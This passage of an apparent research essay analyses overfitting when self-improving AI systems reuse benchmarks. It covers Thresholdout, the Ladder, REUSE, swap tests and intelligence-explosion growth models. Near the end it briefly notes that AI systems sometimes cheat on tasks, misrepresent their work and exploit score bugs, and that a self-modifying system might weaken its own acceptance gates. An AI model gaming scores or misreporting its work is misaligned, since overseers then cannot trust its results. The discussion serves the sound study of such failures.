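*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. The paper describes a simulation with 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half of the points were used for training and the rest were held out. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated noticeably with the label, in the same direction, in both halves, then let 500 of them vote on each label. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half.

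The false accuracy comes from adding up many tiny biases. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by chance, and each of them matches the held-out labels only about 50.6% of the time. A vote of these attributes is right about 63% of the time on those labels and 50% of the time on new ones. An ordinary significance test would not have caught the error, because with 10,000 held-out points, a score of 63% is about 26 standard errors above chance.

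### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions about the held-out set. For each question, such as how well an attribute predicts the label, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering questions altogether.

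The noise limits how much any single data point can affect the answers. This idea comes from privacy research. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them use up the budget. In their simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. It also let the analyst build a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were informative. These tests used looser settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover them.

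In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) address the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores each team's submissions on hidden labels. They describe a simple attack in which a team submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. By the same arithmetic as above, 400 submissions against 4,000 labels would give a score of about 57%.

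The Ladder blocks this attack by releasing less information. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so few different sequences of reported scores are possible. The error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows with the number of submissions. RRSI's noise band is a similar margin, but its proposer still sees the scores.

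Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were very close to the original ones. Little overfitting had occurred in the original competition, where the teams had not behaved like the attacker in the theory.

### REUSE: counting every possible history

Sun and colleagues adapted these ideas to self-improving systems in a method called REUSE. In each round, a proposer suggests up to $K$ changes. REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on the same $n$ evaluation tasks, then shows the proposer only which change it accepted, if any. The proposer may use other data freely.

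For tasks with a pass or fail result, the comparison is a sign test. Let $n_+$ be the number of tasks that only the changed system passes, $n_-$ the number that only the current system passes, and $M=n_++n_-$. If the change made no real difference, each of these $M$ tasks would be like a coin toss. The probability of at least $n_+$ heads is

$$\pi=\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\big]$$

and a small value is evidence of a real improvement.

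How small it must be depends on how many histories are possible. If the loop has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, those acceptances could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time. That makes $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories. Each history fixes the next candidates without any further reference to the evaluation data, so an ordinary test is valid for every one of them. REUSE divides the permitted error $\alpha$ among all these comparisons, and each gets

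$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The shares add up to no more than $\alpha$, so the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run is at most $\alpha$. By default, half of each share goes to the sign test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, there are two candidates per round, and the changed and current systems differ on 100 tasks. An ordinary 5% test would accept a change that wins 59 of them. In round 1, REUSE divides 5% by 8 and requires 65 wins. In round 3, after one acceptance, it divides 5% by 576 and requires 70 wins.

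The smallest gain that a reused benchmark can detect rises steeply over a long search. With 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round and systems that differ on 10% of tasks, Sun and colleagues' formula puts it at about 2.7 points in round 1 and about 9.5 points by round 200, after 12 acceptances.

Even yes-or-no answers leak information about the evaluation set. A proposer can attach a useless quirk to a small real improvement, sized so that the change passes only if the quirk happens to raise the score on that set. After many rounds, it can combine the quirks that raised the score into one change with no real benefit. Sun and colleagues prove that this trick defeats a broad class of acceptance rules unless the required evidence grows with the number of acceptances, at roughly the rate it does in REUSE.

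### Seventy-five false promotions and no lost accuracy

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on predicting forest type from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that trains a classifier. They ran every method with 30 random seeds and measured true gains on 50,000 examples that no method used. The table shows the average gain in percentage points and the total false promotions for two sizes of evaluation set.

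| Acceptance rule | Gain, 2,000 examples | False | Gain, 10,000 examples | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins (best-of-K) | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, best-of-K accepted 390 changes, 19% of which were false promotions, while REUSE accepted 97 with no false promotions. The final systems were still equally good on average.

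The comparison gives REUSE an advantage that has little to do with its error formula. REUSE built up drafts using 20,000 separate development examples and tested a draft on the evaluation set only when the draft already looked clearly better. In later runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. The other methods' proposers also received development scores, but their acceptance rules didn't use them. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE use the 2,000 evaluation examples in every round, it accepted only one change per run.

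The experiment also did little to test the protection against adaptation. Dividing 5% among all comparisons ignores adaptation, yet that rule produced no false promotions either. Most of the 75 errors probably came from picking candidates that won by chance, since a plain 5% test cut the errors to four.

### When false promotions are cheap

Best-of-K made about 2.5 false promotions per run, and the worst lowered true accuracy by 0.89 points. Larger losses were unlikely because they would usually show up on 2,000 examples. If two systems differ on 10% of examples, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.7 points, so a change that loses 3 points would almost never look like a gain. Some of the 75 false promotions may have been tiny improvements, since the test of true gains is also somewhat noisy.

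Mistakes were also easy to reverse, because the program trained every classifier from scratch and a bad setting had no further effect once a later change replaced it. And there were plenty of real improvements to find, about ten per run.

The two methods had equal averages, but four of the 30 REUSE runs gained about 10 points, while no best-of-K run gained more than 7.4. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged 6.5. Drafts that combine several changes may sometimes reach good settings that single steps miss, so the equal averages don't rule out a benefit or a drawback from avoiding false promotions.

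False promotions would do more harm on a small benchmark. With the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so luck could hide a serious loss. REUSE would help little there, because with eight candidates in round 1, a change would have to win at least 11 tasks and lose none, a gain of 12 points. False promotions also do more harm when real improvements are rare, as on the LABS formulas, or when a change has bad side effects that the score doesn't measure. For example, Anthropic's alignment methods probably made models worse at following instructions.

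### Why reused benchmarks often hold up

Reusing benchmarks has led to much less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory allows, because the theory assumes an analyst who exploits every leak. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes two reanalyses from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

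Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that researchers who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their best one are in effect running the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues offer the related explanation that successful training strategies can be described in a few words, and so can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

The mathematics again counts possibilities. Suppose someone rebuilds a model from a message of at most $B$ tokens, drawn from a vocabulary $V$, without seeing the validation data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's validation error differs from its true error by at most

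$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is about 6 points with 50,000 validation examples and 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally plausible.

Their experiments are more informative. A Claude agent searched for good models on eight datasets, including photographs, text and census records. A second agent compressed each successful strategy into a short prompt, and a third tried to reproduce the result using only that prompt and the training data. With a 32-token prompt, the third agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points in the searches. With an empty prompt, it did only as well as the first attempt in the original search, so the prompts carried useful information.

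In another test, the searching agent was told only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than an agent that saw full scores, so it apparently didn't need most of the numerical detail in the scores.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. None of these 38 points survived compression to 128 tokens. The same check flagged 6 of the other 64 points, so it detects this kind of overfitting well, though the overfitting here was unusually blatant.

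The explanation has limits that matter for self-improving agents. All eight validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, whereas Hu and Tang's loops used 16 tuning instances. Their scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points even though the instructions they rewrote were presumably short too, so brevity cannot make up for so little data. Brevity also doesn't protect against distribution shift. For example, the OfficeQA shortcut of looking for units just above a table fits easily into 32 tokens.

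### What self-improvement studies report

How much benchmark reuse matters depends on whether researchers check their results on other tasks. Chen and colleagues searched for papers up to October 17, 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement, and found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers apply the term to their own system.

Only 60% of the 90 tested the result on tasks not used for selection. Another 30% reported some further evaluation, but they also used those tasks for selection, tested only part of the main result on separate tasks, or did not explain how the tasks were kept separate. Only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole loop, and 19% used an acceptance rule that accounted for noise.

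The true figures may be lower, because an AI assistant did most of the coding and was more generous than people were. Among the 22 self-improvement studies in a random sample that people checked, 45% used separate tasks and 14% evaluated repeats. These figures are rough because there were so few studies.

Unchecked gains may still be real, but some studies that did check found problems. In 24 of the 114 studies, the reported gains carried over only partly or not at all, though in six of these the problem affected a baseline or a rejected variant. In one study of heart recordings, the error rate on the feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, while the gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Most studies did not report their scores in a form that would reveal such a pattern.

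### The swap test

Even a gain on new tasks shows only that the final system is better, not that it has become better at making improvements, which is the central claim of recursive self-improvement. The improver and the system it works on change together, so a rising score is not enough to tell whether the improver has gotten better.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B, because B is easier to improve. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks far better, although the two improvers are equally good.

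A swap test separates the two explanations:

1. Make two identical copies of one starting system.
2. Have the earlier improver work on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same budget.
3. Compare the results on tasks that neither improver used.

Equal scores between the starting systems are not enough, because A and B also have equal scores. The ignition test of AIDE² is a swap test that uses Weco's hand-built agent in place of an earlier version of the evolved agent.

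Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of these report some related comparison. Only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with a matched budget. Three more used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets matched. Another seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It does not isolate the improver's skill, because the two loops soon work on different systems.

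The few proper swap tests are mostly encouraging. In a study of the MetaRSI system, the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. In STOP, an earlier program that rewrites its own improver, the later improver was better than its predecessor on GPT-4, but not on the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

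## How overfitting changes the case for compounding self-improvement

A swap test can show that a loop's improver got better, but an intelligence explosion also requires each round of improvement to bring the next one sooner. Several researchers have modeled when this would happen. Their models have no term for overfitting, but one is easy to add.

### The compounding argument

Yudkowsky illustrates compounding self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom emits neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. For a self-improving AI, the corresponding number is how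 much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky gives an argument for each of three possible outcomes. Progress might fizzle because many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement, and researchers make the easy discoveries first. It might continue at a steady exponential rate, as the world economy has, with AI systems gradually joining human researchers. Or it might explode because an AI could rewrite its own software, whereas people could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

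Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this into a model with a threshold that researchers can estimate. They assume that AI systems already do all AI research and that hardware is fixed. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the next two need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it first.

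The returns parameter $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Write $S$ for efficiency and $E$ for cumulative effort, in units that make the constants equal to 1:

$$S=E^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=S$$

The second equation holds because software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Together they give the growth rate of efficiency:

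$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=r\,S^{\,1-1/r}$$

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if $r$ is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and falls if $r$ is below 1. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, which is 1.35 times as long for $r=0.7$ and 0.63 times as long for $r=3$.

The model leaves out several obstacles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow steps such as training runs, which can take three months or more. The model also assumes that any number of researchers can usefully divide up the work. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that assumption implausible but still concludes that automated research will probably lead to an explosion.

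Other feedback loops have the opposite effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds progress in other research sectors and the extra money that a growing economy can spend on research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. So a software loop below the threshold could still be part of a larger loop that exceeds it.

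### Adding a transfer ratio

Suppose a loop runs for ten rounds and gains 10% on its tuning set each time. Its performance on that set rises by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or 2.59, regardless of how much of the gain transfers to new problems. If the whole gain transfers, performance on new problems rises by the same factor. If half of each gain transfers, it rises by a factor of $1.05^{10}$, or 1.63, and if none does, it stays the same.

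The same discount works in the growth model. Let $M$ be measured efficiency, with $M=E^{\,r}$, and let $t$ be the share of each small proportional gain that is real. Then

$$\frac{dS}{S}=t\,\frac{dM}{M},\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=M^{\,t}=E^{\,rt}$$

The number of researchers the hardware can run depends on real efficiency, so $dE/dt=S$ as before. The only change is that $rt$ takes the place of $r$, and growth accelerates only if

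$$rt>1$$

To explode, a loop with $r=2$ therefore needs more than half of its measured gains to be real. Above that threshold, the discount still delays the explosion. If $r=2$ and the first real doubling takes one month, the explosion in the model comes after 3.4 months when $t=1$ and 9.2 months when $t=0.6$.

For self-improvement to compound, a gain has to transfer to the work of making further improvements. Transfer to held-out coding tasks or new images is not enough. VeLO trained ordinary networks far faster than Adam, but it was no better at training learned optimizers, so its $t$ in this sense was about zero. AIDE47 beat its starting point on four outside benchmarks, but the ignition test could not show whether it had become a better improver. MetaRSI's swap test is more encouraging, since the updated improver did better than the original.

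Wasted effort delays accelerating growth, whereas inflated gains can change the threshold for it. If half of all research goes into useless changes but the scores are accurate, then $S=(E/2)^r$, and growth still accelerates whenever $r$ is above 1. False promotions change the threshold only if the estimate of $r$ counted their apparent gains as progress.

### When the discount counts twice

If an estimate of $r$ is based on real progress, such as the falling cost of useful work, it already reflects any gains that failed to transfer. Multiplying it by $t$ would count the same loss twice. This discount is right only for estimates based on benchmark scores, and only to the extent that researchers overfit those benchmarks.

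Most published estimates do use benchmarks. They compare the yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of performance with the yearly growth in research effort. When both change exponentially, $r$ is the first rate divided by the second. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for five fields from Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate for language models, whose efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The table shows each central estimate and the smallest share of measured gains that would have to be real for growth to accelerate.

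| Field | Returns parameter | Smallest $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | none is enough |

The right discount probably differs from row to row. Improvements in image recognition largely carried over when Recht and colleagues built new test sets, so $t$ should be close to 1 there. The language-model figure is more vulnerable to overfitting because it is based mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. Developers can optimize for this benchmark, so a small new model may match an older, larger one on these questions but not on other work. Tadepalli averaged this measure with three based on training efficiency,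 which should reduce the problem.

Eth and Davidson's overall estimate also needs a discount because some of the gains it counts may not carry over to other domains. They raise the historical figures, perhaps by up to a factor of two, for improvements made after training, such as better prompts and harnesses, then raise them again for new abilities to reach a range of 1 to 4. Part of their evidence is that a single post-training improvement often matches a fivefold increase in training compute "in particular domains". The experiments on harness evolution suggest that such gains often shrink outside the domain where they were found. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress relied on growing amounts of hardware, but that correction does not account for overfitting.

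A modest discount makes a large difference near the threshold. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and 56% of the simulated values exceed 1. If those values roughly follow a log-normal distribution, a transfer ratio of 0.8 would cut that share to about 36%, and a ratio of 0.5 would cut it to about 8%. The interval is wide enough that $r$ is at least as uncertain as $t$. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that work on this question has so far relied on flawed data and models.

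Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates this from measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete. The central estimate is 3.45, also against a threshold of 1, so $t$ would have to fall below 0.29 to reverse the result. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

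### A statistical limit on self-modification

The growth model takes $t$ as given. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a self-modifying system can have any guarantee that its gains on limited data are real.

Their answer depends on capacity, which is how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points that are not in a row into any two groups, but cannot do this for any set of four points. A family with a high VC dimension can fit a lot of noise.

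Ordinary learning theory assumes a fixed family of predictors, but a self-modifying system can enlarge that family. Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe a polynomial classifier that may raise its degree whenever this improves its score on the data at hand. Each increase looks beneficial, but without a cap on the degree, capacity grows without limit. A coding agent that keeps adding memories, templates and planning steps could have the same problem. The family that matters is the reachable family, which contains every predictor the system could end up with under its own rule for accepting changes.

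Their main theorem concerns a strong form of learnability. For any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples must be enough, whatever distribution they come from. The theorem holds that this is possible if and only if the reachable family has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is at most $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error on $n$ examples differs from the true error by no more than about

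$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

times a constant. This applies to every reachable predictor at once, so it doesn't matter how the search chose among them. If the dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples there is some distribution that requires more.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn this into a rule with two gates. A change must keep the system inside a family of capacity at most $K$, and it must lower the validation error by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. The $2\varepsilon$ covers the case in which the validation error is $\varepsilon$ above the old system's true error and $\varepsilon$ below the new one's. Every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 points, the system can accept at most ten changes. To get below 10%, it needs a larger family,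 and therefore more data to keep $\varepsilon$ small.

Three assumptions carry the guarantee:

1. All the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A system that takes on harder tasks as it improves breaks this assumption, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that changing data would need other mathematical tools.
2. The designers choose the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the validation data.
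3. The system cannot weaken the gates. If it can edit its own acceptance rule, something else has to guard that rule, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to have fully solved this problem.

The negative half of the theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but a laboratory only needs its system to work on the problems it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that deep learning often does far better than such bounds predict.

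The infinite case also doesn't arise in practice, because a harness of at most 10,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has a finite number of versions and a VC dimension of at most about 166,000. But at that dimension, with the constant set to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 5 points would require about 66 million validation tasks, and Terminal-Bench has 89. The theorem therefore shows that for systems of realistic size, confidence in the gains has to come from something other than a general guarantee, though it doesn't show that compounding must fail.

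### Why the older record may mislead

Much of the evidence on overfitting comes from solvers, small neural networks and early language models, and it may not apply to future systems. Yudkowsky warns against "reference class tennis", in which each side of a debate picks the historical trend that suits it. He recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, should keep its old pace once machines far exceeded the human brain. Yudkowsky thought the trend depended on the engineers behind it, so it should not hold once those engineers became faster. He recommends looking for the causes of a trend before extending it.

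How well tuning gains transfer to new problems depends partly on the number and variety of tuning instances, the noise in the scores, and whether the scores measure what they are meant to. Self-improving AI systems may have an advantage in several of these.

Language models bring prior knowledge to the search. SMAC's only information about SAT solving came from scores and instance features, whereas a language model can discard a change because it makes no sense. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to reason more from first principles and to remove bugs before running an experiment. A search that tests fewer bad ideas is less likely to select one that scored well by luck. Prior knowledge doesn't fully prevent overfitting, however. Language models also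 wrote the bin-packing functions that failed on unfamiliar item sizes, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 produced harnesses closely fitted to a legal benchmark.

Laboratories can also collect fresh data. Researchers who tuned solvers usually had a fixed collection of formulas, but a company whose models have millions of users sees new tasks every day. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research suits quick feedback because agents can test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. They expect feedback to be slower and noisier in fields such as biology. Real use can be a convincing test, as it was for Google's scheduling function, which worked in the company's data centers for over a year. Data from use are less helpful when nobody knows the right answer, since users may approve of work with errors they did not notice.

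Varied training tasks are also becoming easier to obtain. VeLO needed a huge amount of computing for its varied training, whereas Xu's agent drew its tasks from five existing benchmarks, and its gains held up on new tasks. Language models can write more tasks, although these may miss the same things the models miss. Developers can also use other defenses against overfitting. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that deep learning's existing methods for controlling overfitting are relevant to self-improving agents, and includes RRSI as an example.

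### Why it may understate the problem

Solver researchers could run thousands of tests on full-size problems. If a frontier training run takes three months, a lab that does one at a time gets four full-scale tests a year, so it has to judge most changes on small models. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how well this works. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic and point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Predicting how one design will scale is probably easier than ranking two designs that differ slightly. For example, the Muon optimizer's lead over AdamW shrank as language models grew.

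Smaller gains also need more testing. If two systems differ on 10% of tasks, a true gain of 1 point equals two standard errors at about 4,000 tasks, and a gain of half a point does so at about 16,000. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty describe a view they attribute to Andrej Karpathy, the mathematician Terence Tao and others, that autonomous AI agents have so far made only the easiest advances in research. If that is right, later gains will be harder to find and harder to tell from noise, as they were on the LABS formulas. Both $r$ and $t$ would then fall as the search went on, and a transfer ratio measured in early rounds would be too high for later ones.

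Successful self-improvement also changes the problems a system is used on. People give a better agent longer and harder tasks, and they use a better training method on larger models. SAT-solver tuning could draw its tuning and test formulas from the same family, but if a self-improving system keeps its old tuning set, that set resembles its current tasks less with every round. Learned optimizers had this problem on runs longer than those they were trained on. Fresh tuning tasks help only if they are updated to match what the system is now used for, and there may be no reliable way to check answers to the hardest ones.

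Finally, a stronger search is more likely to find flaws in a score. Suppose one program in a million exploits a bug that earns full marks. A search that tries a thousand programs will probably miss such a program, but one that tries ten million will probably find one, and no program that works as intended can score higher. Even SMAC quickly found the settings that made Glucose give wrong answers, and Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. However, more capable agents do not always exploit scores more. AIDE85 produced fewer reward hacks than the agent it evolved from.
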